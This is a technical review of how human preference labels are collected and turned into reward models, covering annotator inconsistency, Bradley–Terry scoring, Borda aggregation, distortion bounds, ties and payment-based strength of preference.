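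Guerdan and colleagues assume that everyone answering the same item breaks ties in the same way, and say that this may not hold in practice. The two groups above violate that assumption. But the model's main application doesn't require two groups of people, because an LLM judge can take the place of the second group.

### Choosing a judge

Before using a language model to judge outputs at scale, developers usually compare candidate models' answers with people's gold labels and choose the model that matches them most often. A judge with the same response sets as the first group would score poorly on this test if it broke ties like the second group. Another judge could score well because it happens to break ties as people do, even if it often misses readings that people consider reasonable.

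This may not matter if the developer wants the judge to copy people's forced answers. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the judge should match people's response sets, because whoever uses it can then decide what to do with unclear cases. A children's website might remove a reply if at least half of people would accept "harmful" as a label. It would then remove the comforting lie whichever of the two groups it had asked, whereas with gold labels the decision would depend on the group.

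They compared the two ways of choosing a judge on 11 tasks, including rating text for toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In the final version of the paper, which tested nine commercial models, the judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth by forced-choice agreement.

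The 31% is a worst case, and it also depends on a simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced answers, so the researchers had to assume a rate, β, at which those people would also have accepted other options. For toxicity, a β of 0.3 would mean that 30% of the people who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers measured β for the language models by asking them in both formats, then tried values from the same range for people. In the August 2025 version, the models' β for judging whether a summary was fluent ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. That range shows that the models handle unclear cases very differently, but not where people fall within it.

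The same version also compares cheaper ways of choosing a judge. One is to keep the full split of human answers, such as 60% "yes" and 40% "no", and look for a judge whose repeated answers have a similar split. While β for people stayed below about 0.2 to 0.3, this worked nearly as well as using response sets. Matching majority labels did worse, even when people rarely accepted a second answer. A company that already has several labels per item can therefore choose a better judge at almost no cost by keeping the full split.

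When indeterminacy is stronger, the researchers suggest asking people for both a forced choice and a response set on a small part of the data. In their simulations, 100 such items were enough to estimate how people break ties and recover most of the benefit. They also recommend adding a "maybe" option where possible, with an instruction to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The instruction matters, but some annotators with no opinion would probably still choose "maybe", much as people in the British survey chose the middle of the scale.

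Response sets, however, don't record which answer a person leans toward. An annotator who finds "harmful" barely defensible and another who nearly chose it would tick the same two boxes. Annotators may also interpret "reasonable" differently, with some ticking only the answers they could give themselves and others ticking any answer they could respect from someone else. Using both formats on at least some items seems better than replacing one with the other, because the forced choice records which answer the person leans toward and the response set records which other answers they consider reasonable.

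### When the same person changes their answer

Both a forced choice and a response set assume that the person has a judgment to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine answers. They reported single cases, such as the repeatedly scored greeting, and also measured how often annotators contradicted themselves.

Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They also compared 100 annotators' ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They judged that three of the pairs meant the same thing in different words. For those three, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons. One annotator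 gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Three pairs are a small sample for estimating a general rate, and the researchers themselves decided which prompts were equivalent. Someone could have read "maximize reactor power output" as an ordinary engineering aim and missed the part about the shutdown mechanism. That misreading wouldn't mean the person has no view on sabotaging reactors. The researchers respond to the broader charge of inattention by noting that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks.

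Inconsistent annotators can change which label a prompt receives. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and annotators' inconsistency correlated with their average harm rating at −0.65. With the small panels typical of RLHF, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

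Part of that figure may come from shrinking the panels. If three of five annotators call a prompt harmful, dropping any two of those three would flip the label, even if those two were consistent. The 13-point gap is harder to explain this way, because removing annotators at random should not consistently raise ratings.

### Can an unstable choice still be a weak preference?

A person who prefers honesty only slightly might choose the honest reply three times out of four. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this because it predicts only the probability of a choice. If asked the same question twice, such a person would contradict themselves 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. Asking twice therefore barely distinguishes a weak preference from none, and a developer who dropped everyone who changed their answer would lose many people whose choices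 are informative.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this, including that a 75% tendency is a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. But they reply that the same statistical model would also fit two kinds of answer that need different treatment. One comes from people with no preference at all, as with the greeting. The other depends on something the trained model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the replies.

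The point about wording seems stronger. With enough data, random answers mostly cancel out, but the effects of wording or task layout don't if all annotators share them. If a technical phrase makes a dangerous request sound safer to most people, a model trained on a thousand of their labels will make the same mistake with high confidence.

When an answer has no preference behind it, the case for deleting its scores depends more on the content. Deleting the scores for a routine greeting loses little, because nobody needs a stable view of one. Both scores for the neutral reply about Kanye, however, could rest on real considerations, so averaging them would be better than deleting them. The proposed scheme does treat such cases differently, recommending care with constructed preferences and exclusion or less weight only for non-attitudes. But a filter that removes whole annotators for their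 overall inconsistency, like the one behind the 18.6%, doesn't make this distinction.

### Whose views a consistency filter removes

In PluriHarms, the filter mostly removed annotators who saw less harm. If they gave low ratings because they weren't reading closely, removing them brings the labels closer to what careful people think. But if they did so because they think harm depends on details, the filter has removed a point of view, and a model trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more requests.

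The published results don't settle which explanation is right. Some of the link could also come from how people use the scale. A strict annotator who gives 100 to every prompt that mentions a reactor will always be consistent about reactors, whatever the prompts ask for. Someone who tries to separate dangerous requests from merely technical ones makes a finer judgment each time, and so has more chances to vary. An annotator who gives everything 0 would also be consistent, but people are unlikely to do this often in a dataset made up largely of worrying requests.

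Checking the annotators' backgrounds would probably not reveal the loss. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, although they could not rule out small effects. The filter would therefore not mainly remove one age group or political side, but a panel could keep the same mix of ages and politics after filtering and still lose most of its permissive members.

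Shetty and colleagues, by contrast, treat disagreement between people as a real difference in perspective, shaped by their social identities and experiences, and train a model to learn how much each demographic trait matters. The two findings are compatible, because a trait can predict what people think without predicting how stable their opinions are. But they suggest different ways for developers to handle dissenting labels. Keeping all of them preserves minority views along with random clicks, while a strict filter removes many of the random clicks but also loses some minority views.

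A fairer filter would check individual answers before judging the annotator. Developers could repeat a small share of prompts word for word and include some pairs that clearly differ in harm. An annotator who rates a borderline request at 30 both times has a stable, permissive view and should stay. One who gives 100 to both a harmless question and a dangerous one is consistent, but may not be judging harm. Developers could also publish the labels with and without the filter to show which prompts' labels changed and in which direction. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering produces a better reward model. Any test of that would need a standard of "better" other than the filtered labels.

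## What a reward model can learn from forced choices between two answers

Even if every annotator were careful and consistent, a reward model trained on their forced choices would miss much of what they think. Training reduces their choices to one score per reply, and the choices of very different groups of people can lead to the same scores.

### From choice rates to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each reply a score, r. The chance that an annotator chooses reply A over reply B is

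P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. Solving for that difference gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)),

which is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

| Share choosing A | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
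| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Developers don't calculate these gaps pair by pair. In the usual design, which Lambert describes, they take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a reply into a single number. For each comparison, they then adjust the model to reduce

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

Suppose 75 of 100 annotators choose A. The average loss is 0.69 if the two replies have equal scores, 0.56 if A scores 1.10 higher, and 0.80 if A scores 3 higher. Training therefore leads to a gap of 1.10, because any larger gap would add more loss on the 25 choices of B than it would remove on the 75 choices of A.

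However, few pairs of replies get 100 annotators. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reply in reward-model data typically appears in only one comparison. Chatbot Arena, which uses the same formula to rank whole models, had an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model across 130 models. A reward model has to make up for missing comparisons by generalising from other conversations. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores for replies to different prompts are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect them.

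### What the formula assumes

Sun and colleagues also set out what the formula assumes about annotators. Each reply has one fixed value, which is the same for everyone. Each annotator perceives that value with some personal error and picks the reply that seems better. The difference between the two errors follows the same logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, for every pair of replies.

On these assumptions, a close vote means that two replies are close in value, and a 75% vote means the same gap in value whether the subject is a gift recommendation or lying to a patient. If people's errors varied more on one subject than on another, the same real gap would produce a closer vote on the first subject, and the reward model would learn a smaller gap.

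Scores also rule out cycles. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, the gaps add up and A has to beat C by 9 to 1. A population can break this rule even when each person in it is consistent, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose three equal groups rank three replies to the frightened patient, from best to worst:

- the honest reply, a question about what the patient wants to know, the comforting lie
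- the question, the lie, the honest reply
- the lie, the honest reply, the question.

Two thirds of people choose the honest reply over the question, two thirds choose the question over the lie, and two thirds choose the lie over the honest reply. No set of scores can match all three majorities. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair.

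*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that in such cases training finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones. Pairs that annotators compared more often count for more, so the worst errors can fall on rare pairs. A perfect fit is possible only if the choice rates could have come from drawing, for each comparison, one reply at random from a pool of chosen replies and one from a separate pool of rejected replies. A developer can create such data by always pairing a good model's reply with a bad model's reply and labeling the good model's reply as chosen. Human choices don't have to follow this pattern.

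### One even vote, three populations

A reward model can fit the votes well without showing what the annotators think. Suppose 100 annotators compare the honest reply (A) with the comforting one (B), and 50 choose A. The model learns a reward gap of zero between the two replies. Saravanan and colleagues proved that three very different populations could produce such a vote. They describe what people think with three quantities, two of which are based on each person's lean, m. This is the chance that the person prefers A minus the chance that they prefer B, so it runs from −1 to +1.

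- Average direction (μ) is the average lean across everyone.
- Persistent disagreement (τ) is the variance of the leans, which measures how far people's stable views differ.
- Non-binary mass (α) is the share of responses that would be "neither" if the format allowed it.

| What the 100 annotators think | μ | τ | α | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is guessing, and favours A as often as B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Average the answers |
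| 50 firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B | 0 | 1 | 0 | Personalise |
| Everyone thinks neither reply should be chosen | 0 | 0 | 1 | Ask for more information, or don't choose |

Forced choices reveal only μ, no matter how many a developer collects. Any test that uses only these choices to tell two of the populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, so it can't reliably pick the right response.

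Lopsided votes are ambiguous too. The only limits on the hidden quantities are

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If 75 of 100 people choose A, μ is 0.5, and as many as half of the responses could really be "neither". For example, 50 people might firmly prefer A while the other 50 reject both replies and toss a coin, which gives A another 25 votes. Only a unanimous vote would rule out such coin tosses. The 75–25 split could also come from 75 firm supporters of A and 25 of B, or from 100 people who each choose A three times in four. The learned gap is 1.10 in all these cases.

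### Repeated questions and an abstention option

Asking the same people twice reveals τ, because

τ = 2 × (D_different − D_same).

Here D_different is the chance that two different people give different answers, and D_same is the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. When the vote is even, two different people disagree half the time, whatever the reason for the split. If the voters form two firm camps, nobody changes their answer, so τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1. If they are all guessing, they change their answers half the time, so τ is 0. But people who toss a coin because they reject both replies also change their answers half the time, so repeating the question isn't enough to tell them apart from people who are guessing.

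An abstention option separates them, because the share of people who use it is α. But it can't distinguish guessers from firm camps on its own, since neither would use it. A developer needs both additions to recover all three quantities.

Saravanan and colleagues turned this into a simple rule. If α is above a cut-off, the system should ask for more information or abstain. Otherwise, it should be personalised to its users if τ is above a cut-off, and the answers should be averaged if not. In simulations with 512 ordinary votes per question, a rule based on those votes alone chose the right one of these three actions about as often as chance. Adding up to 64 repeats revealed the firm camps, and adding up to 64 answers with an abstention option revealed the "neither" cases, but reliably identifying all three situations required both.

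These tests used synthetic data generated from the proofs, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that annotators behave this way. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a guess look like a firm opinion. Those who think "neither" may also not choose between the two answers with equal probability. If they usually pick the longer reply, even the estimate of μ will be wrong. Saravanan and colleagues assumed equal probabilities because that is the most favourable case for forced choices, so relaxing the assumption only strengthens their negative result.

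A high τ also doesn't show that people's values differ, because stable differences in how they interpret a word such as "helpful" would raise it too.

Another obstacle is the amount of data required. The theorem requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers to guarantee the right response to a single question with 95% confidence when both quantities are 0.1 away from their cut-offs. Far fewer were enough in the simulations, but even 64 is much more than most comparisons get. It seems more realistic to repeat a small share of questions and estimate the average level of persistent disagreement in the whole dataset.

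### How conflicting preferences become one ranking

When annotators do split into groups with different preferences, a standard reward model still has to give each reply one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' answers but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by a voting rule called Borda count, which here is a reply's average chance of beating the other replies.

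Halpern and colleagues' proof starts from the best fit, where each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its real average win rate. Otherwise, changing the reply's score would reduce the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so replies with higher real averages must have higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets every reply have its own score, so a real reward model only approximates the rule. Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, also follows Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

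Suppose, for example, that 55 of 100 annotators rank the honest reply first, the question second and the lie third, while the other 45 rank the question first, the lie second and the honest reply third.

| Reply | Against honest | Against question | Against lie | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Question | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Lie | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The question gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer the honest reply. Without the lie in the data, the honest reply would have won by 55 to 45. So the order of two replies can depend on whether the developer included a third, even one that everybody thinks is worse than the question. Adding several reworded copies of the lie would increase the question's lead. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which easily produce many versions of the same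 answer.

The question may still be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable replies over polarising ones, though critics say it rewards blandness. But few developers choose this rule deliberately, and a seemingly technical step can replace it with another. If a developer first reduces the labels for each pair to a majority vote, training ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win. The honest reply wins two, the question one and the lie none, so labels from the same 100 people now put the honest reply first.

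Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. In an early Anthropic dataset, annotators chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the two combined. They tested how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

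| Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was not given the goal behind each label, so it could still give a harmful reply a high score if the reply was very helpful. The researchers also trained models on the combined data to predict a range of possible scores for each reply. Ranking replies by the bottom of that range instead of its average reduced how often one model preferred harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This method could help when nobody recorded the context. When a developer knows which goal each annotator was given, keeping that information seems simpler than trying to infer it later.

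### A mild majority and a strongly affected minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. A minority need this information to work out whether they can afford college.

Suppose 80 of 100 users are well off and everyone always chooses the reply they prefer. The reply that mentions the grants loses 80 to 20, which gives a score gap of −1.39. The vote would be the same if the other 20 users hardly cared which reply they got.

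If people with weak preferences don't always choose the same reply, the votes might contain some information about preference strength. The well-off students would sometimes choose the reply about grants, while the low-income students almost always would. The table below assumes that each student follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores. The 80 well-off students score the reply about grants 0.5 lower than the other reply, so they choose it 38% of the time.

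| Gap in its favour for the other 20 | Votes for the reply about grants | Gap the reward model learns | True average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.3% | −0.03 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.00 | +0.6 |
| 10 | 50.2% | +0.01 | +1.6 |

In the top row, the reward model scores the reply without the grants slightly higher, although including them is better for users on average. Doubling the minority's stake from 5 to 10 barely changes the vote, because these students already choose the reply about grants more than 99% of the time.

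Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from forced choices between two answers can always rank replies by their average benefit. They also show that the ranking is correct under certain conditions, which roughly require people's individual differences to be spread in the same way around every reply's average. This rules out replies that a few people need badly and most people don't.

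They do not recommend that developers give strong preferences full weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count has its own problem, because annotators can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

### How much welfare comparisons can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply, and use a number β for how reliably people choose the reply that is better for them. If β is 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99.3% of the time, and someone who values A only 0.1 more than B chooses it 62% of the time. A training method's distortion is

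best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves,

for the population where this ratio is worst, with unlimited data.

The middle row of the student table is an example with β = 5. Mentioning the grants has a utility of 1 for 20 students, and leaving them out has a utility of 0.1 for the other 80. Mentioning them therefore has 2.5 times the average utility (0.20 versus 0.08), yet the vote is almost even.

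Gölz and colleagues' proof uses the same idea with many replies. One of them is very valuable to a small minority, and the groups are balanced so that every vote comes out at exactly 50%. The data would look the same whichever reply was the valuable one, so a method can only guess, and with many replies it will almost always guess wrong. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

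(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. In other words, no method can promise more than about 40% of the best average utility.

The guarantee for RLHF is weaker. If training can change the model freely, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that number, or about 6.4 when β is 5. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the one they started with, and under that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. One cause is that the reward model fits rare pairs poorly, as Pukdee and colleagues' result implies. If most comparisons involve one popular reply that the restricted model can rarely produce, its output depends on how the other replies are scored, and those scores may put them in the wrong order.

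Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that doesn't use scores. It trains a model whose replies would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model that is equally close to the starting point. Without that closeness restriction, a model trained on the three groups whose preferences formed a cycle would give each reply a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, about 2.5 when β is 5. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole population and not subgroups, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out, so the low-income students could still do much worse.

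These are worst cases, and they don't show how much welfare real chatbots lose. They also assume that one person's utility can be added to another's, which is controversial. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one reply worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would think the first fairer.

Repeated comparisons could reduce the loss, because they show how consistently each person prefers one reply. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many a researcher would need from each person on each task. The obvious method is to estimate the gap in utility between the two replies for each person, then average the results. The estimates are biased, because the method caps any that exceed the largest possible gap but keeps those that are too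 low. It needs about four times as many repeats to detect a difference in average utility half as large. Aiyer and Shao's corrected methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time the difference halves, and the two researchers prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

Even a few repeats may be hard to get. In the Chatbot Arena data, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each across all their questions. The approach also works only if people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak. A well-off student with a mild but consistent preference for skipping the grants would appear to care as much as a poor student who always wants to read about them. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, but far from always. Consistency therefore seems to be related to strength,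 but not closely enough to replace asking people how strong their preferences are.

### The case for forced choices

Forced choices have advantages over numerical ratings. Pukdee and colleagues note that people often find it far easier to say which reply they prefer than to give calibrated scores. Comparisons also don't need a shared scale. One annotator's 5 may be another's 7, but both can say which reply is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained on people's actual utilities would learn the correct average even with hidden context. Collecting those utilities would require every low-income student to report a large number and every well-off student a small one on the same scale, and the experiments on rating scales give little reason to expect this.

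Sun and colleagues add that a reward model may only need to put replies in the right order. If software generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the gaps between scores don't matter. This defence is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where the gaps affect how far the model changes. In the standard theory, a gap of 1.10 triples the odds of the higher-scoring reply relative to the other, and doubling the strength of training raises that factor to nine. An exaggerated gap could therefore make the trained model much more one-sided than its annotators.

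Recording only the winner of each comparison can improve a ranking. *When Less Is More* (2025) simulated ranking 10 or 20 items whose true scores were close together. Reducing graded comparisons to wins and losses brought the results closer to the true order, and the advantage was larger when the data was noisier. The simulations assumed a single true order, so they support using binary choices to deal with noise, but not to deal with differences in values.

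Forced choices work best when one reply is clearly better. Pukdee and colleagues show that larger gaps take fewer comparisons to learn, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the standard methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. A clear vote also limits how many "neither" judgments the forced choice could have hidden. If 98 of 100 annotators choose the reply with the correct drug dose, μ is 0.96, so at most 4% of the responses could have been "neither". With a 75% vote, the limit was 50%. A developer with a limited budget could keep plain forced choices for most pairs, and use repeats and an abstention option where the vote is close. This would still miss some strongly affected minorities, because a vote of 98 to 2 doesn't show how much the two dissenters have at stake.

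## Feedback that records ties, strength, separate criteria or reasons

Developers can recover some of the information that forced choices lose by asking annotators to report ties, say how much better one reply is, judge the replies on several criteria, or explain their choices. The extra answers help only if the training method can use them, and most methods eventually reduce them to a single score.

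### Ties

A tie button costs annotators little. Ou and colleagues found that allowing ties in rankings did not reliably change how long people took. Training is harder, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts only wins and losses. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proposed using an extension from 1967 that adds one number, θ, for how readily people call a tie. If *d* is reply A's score minus reply B's, then

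P(A better) = 1 / (1 + θe^−d)

P(B better) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A better) × P(B better).

When θ is 1, ties never occur and the formula is the ordinary one. The table below shows how raising θ affects two replies with a score gap of 1.10. The last column gives the gap an ordinary reward model would learn if annotators had no tie option and tossed a coin whenever they would have chosen a tie.

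| θ | A better | Tie | B better | Gap learned from forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 60% | 26% | 14% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 38% | 56% | 6% | 0.65 |

If θ were 5, the forced choices would split about 66 to 34, and the learned gap would be roughly 40% too small. A would still rank higher, so the error matters mainly in reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the gap as well as the order.

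To train on ties, developers set the loss to −ln of the probability of the annotator's answer. With θ at 5, a recorded tie adds 0.41 to the loss if the two replies' scores are equal and 1.66 if they are 3 apart, so training pulls the scores of tied replies together.

The 2024 experiments were preliminary, because Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human data with ties. Instead, they used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to label which pairs of replies in an Anthropic dataset were equally good. Llama found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen found 3,553. The researchers then trained small chatbots on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, and used the model that had not labelled the ties to judge the results. The more ties the mixture contained, the more often the judge preferred the chatbot with tie-aware training to one with ordinary training. The advantage was clearest when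 every pair was a tie, but that comparison favours tie-aware training, because the ordinary method could then learn only from choices between replies that a model had called equal.

They also tried correcting existing forced choices for the missing ties. This raised a very small model's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices from 53.3% to 60.4%, although that was the best result from three values of θ.

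A few months later, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected human data for *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos on three criteria, choosing A, B or a tie for each. The researchers trained one reward model with the ordinary formula and another with the tie formula, then tested both on 26,500 new pairs.

| Criterion | Ties included: ordinary | Ties included: tie-aware | Ties left out: ordinary | Ties left out: tie-aware |
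|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Quality of motion | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match with the prompt | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |

Both models could label a pair a tie when the scores were close, and the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best for each model. Even so, the ordinary model did barely better on motion than random scores. Random scores reached 59.1% in the same test, probably because ties were so common that labelling nearly every pair a tie was often correct. The tie formula clearly helped on two criteria and made almost no difference on the third. Accuracy on the pairs that weren't ties stayed about the same, so the gain came from recognising ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a more recent video project, uses the same formula, also with θ set to 5.

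### What a recorded tie means

The formula treats a tie as evidence that two scores are close. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned a similar assumption in rankings of whole chatbots in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in their three Chatbot Arena datasets were draws. The median in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* was only 11.4%, so the share of draws must depend heavily on the sample or on what counts as a draw.

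Rating systems borrowed from chess move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. In one study, skipping those updates made the ratings slightly better at predicting later votes (by 1–3% in relative terms), even though the later votes included draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a draw was.

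This is less of a problem for a reward model, which scores individual replies. A strong chatbot and a weak one can both name the capital of France, and the two replies then deserve similar scores even though one chatbot is better. Assuming that tied replies deserve similar scores is less safe for value judgments. If an annotator can't rank honesty against kindness and can only choose "tie", training will pull the two replies' scores together even though the annotator didn't judge them equal.

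Developers can also create ties that no annotator reported. *SoliReward* (2025) paired videos that annotators had labeled individually, for example for deformities. Two videos with the same bad label may be bad to very different degrees. A reward model that treated 150,000 such pairs as ties was less accurate than one trained without them.

Ties also complicate the testing of reward models. *IsoVRBench* (2026) compared nine video reward models, including VisionReward, which rated 21% of pairs as ties. VisionReward ranked seventh when ties counted as errors and second when they were excluded. Counting ties as errors rewards guessing, while excluding them lets a model skip hard pairs without penalty.

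### How much better one reply is

Many projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer a reply, but Lambert describes reducing the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training as the most common practice. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its loss included a margin, *m*, which was larger for stronger preferences:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)).

With a margin of 3, a score gap of 3 gives the same loss as a gap of 0 would without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

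Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a more basic reason to record strength. Ordinal feedback records only which reply is better, while cardinal feedback also records by how much. In their example, a developer chooses between two models that differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better style on the other two, and each improvement is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A's one improvement is worth far more than B's two combined (100 against 0.4).

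No training method can always find the best model from ordinal feedback alone. The proof uses an example with two developers and two models, where one model is better on a first prompt and the other is better on a second. Both developers agree about which reply is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their ordinal data is identical, so any method must give them the same model, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

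Siththaranjan and colleagues' result about low-income students depended on people wanting different things, but this one applies even to a single person whose choices are perfectly consistent. It requires only that training can't improve every reply at once. In one training run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, 27 of 100 test examples ended with a higher loss than they started with, which suggests that such trade-offs occur.

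However, the proof covers only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. An annotator could also say whether the medical correction or the better style is the more important improvement. That answer is also ordinal, but it would distinguish the two developers.

### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments on replies from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labelers estimated that naming an amount made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer, but nobody timed them.

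After rescaling, one pair about common data structures had a value of 6.34. The better reply explained several of them, and the other contained only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. A pair of adequate definitions of "nuclear family" had a value of 0.13. Nearly everyone might choose the same reply in both pairs, so even repeated votes could miss the difference in strength.

To train on these amounts, the researchers adjusted the scores to reduce

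(r_better − r_worse − w)²,

where *w* is the stated payment. The loss is smallest when the score gap equals the payment. They used a version of this method that skips the separate reward model, and compared it with direct preference optimization, which uses only the choices.

The clearest evidence comes from a deliberately simple experiment. Experienced labelers judged replies to three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Training on payments favored the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where training on payments favored the preferred model 91.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for training on choices. Choices alone were usually enough, but payments helped in the minority of cases where counting wins gave the wrong answer.

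In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact strengths, training on strengths gave a 50% higher average reward, but human payments are noisier. The table shows Whitfill and Slocum's results from training a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the real data.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the reply people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with larger payments counting more | 52.8% | 56.7% |
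| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on payments improved substance but made style somewhat worse. But both chatbots favored the preferred reply at a rate close to chance, and both lost almost every contest with GPT-4. The experiment gives some support to the idea that training on payments shifts a model's priorities, but it is weak evidence of how much a leading model would gain.

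Money is also an awkward unit for values, because a rich annotator may offer $10 for an improvement that a poorer one values just as much but prices at $1. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall. If one annotator states $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements and another states $10, $20 and $30, their rescaled answers are identical, whether the second is richer or has more at stake. Whitfill and Slocum partly avoid this problem by treating the data as evidence of a single developer's priorities. This is reasonable for a company deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to weigh the needs of different users.

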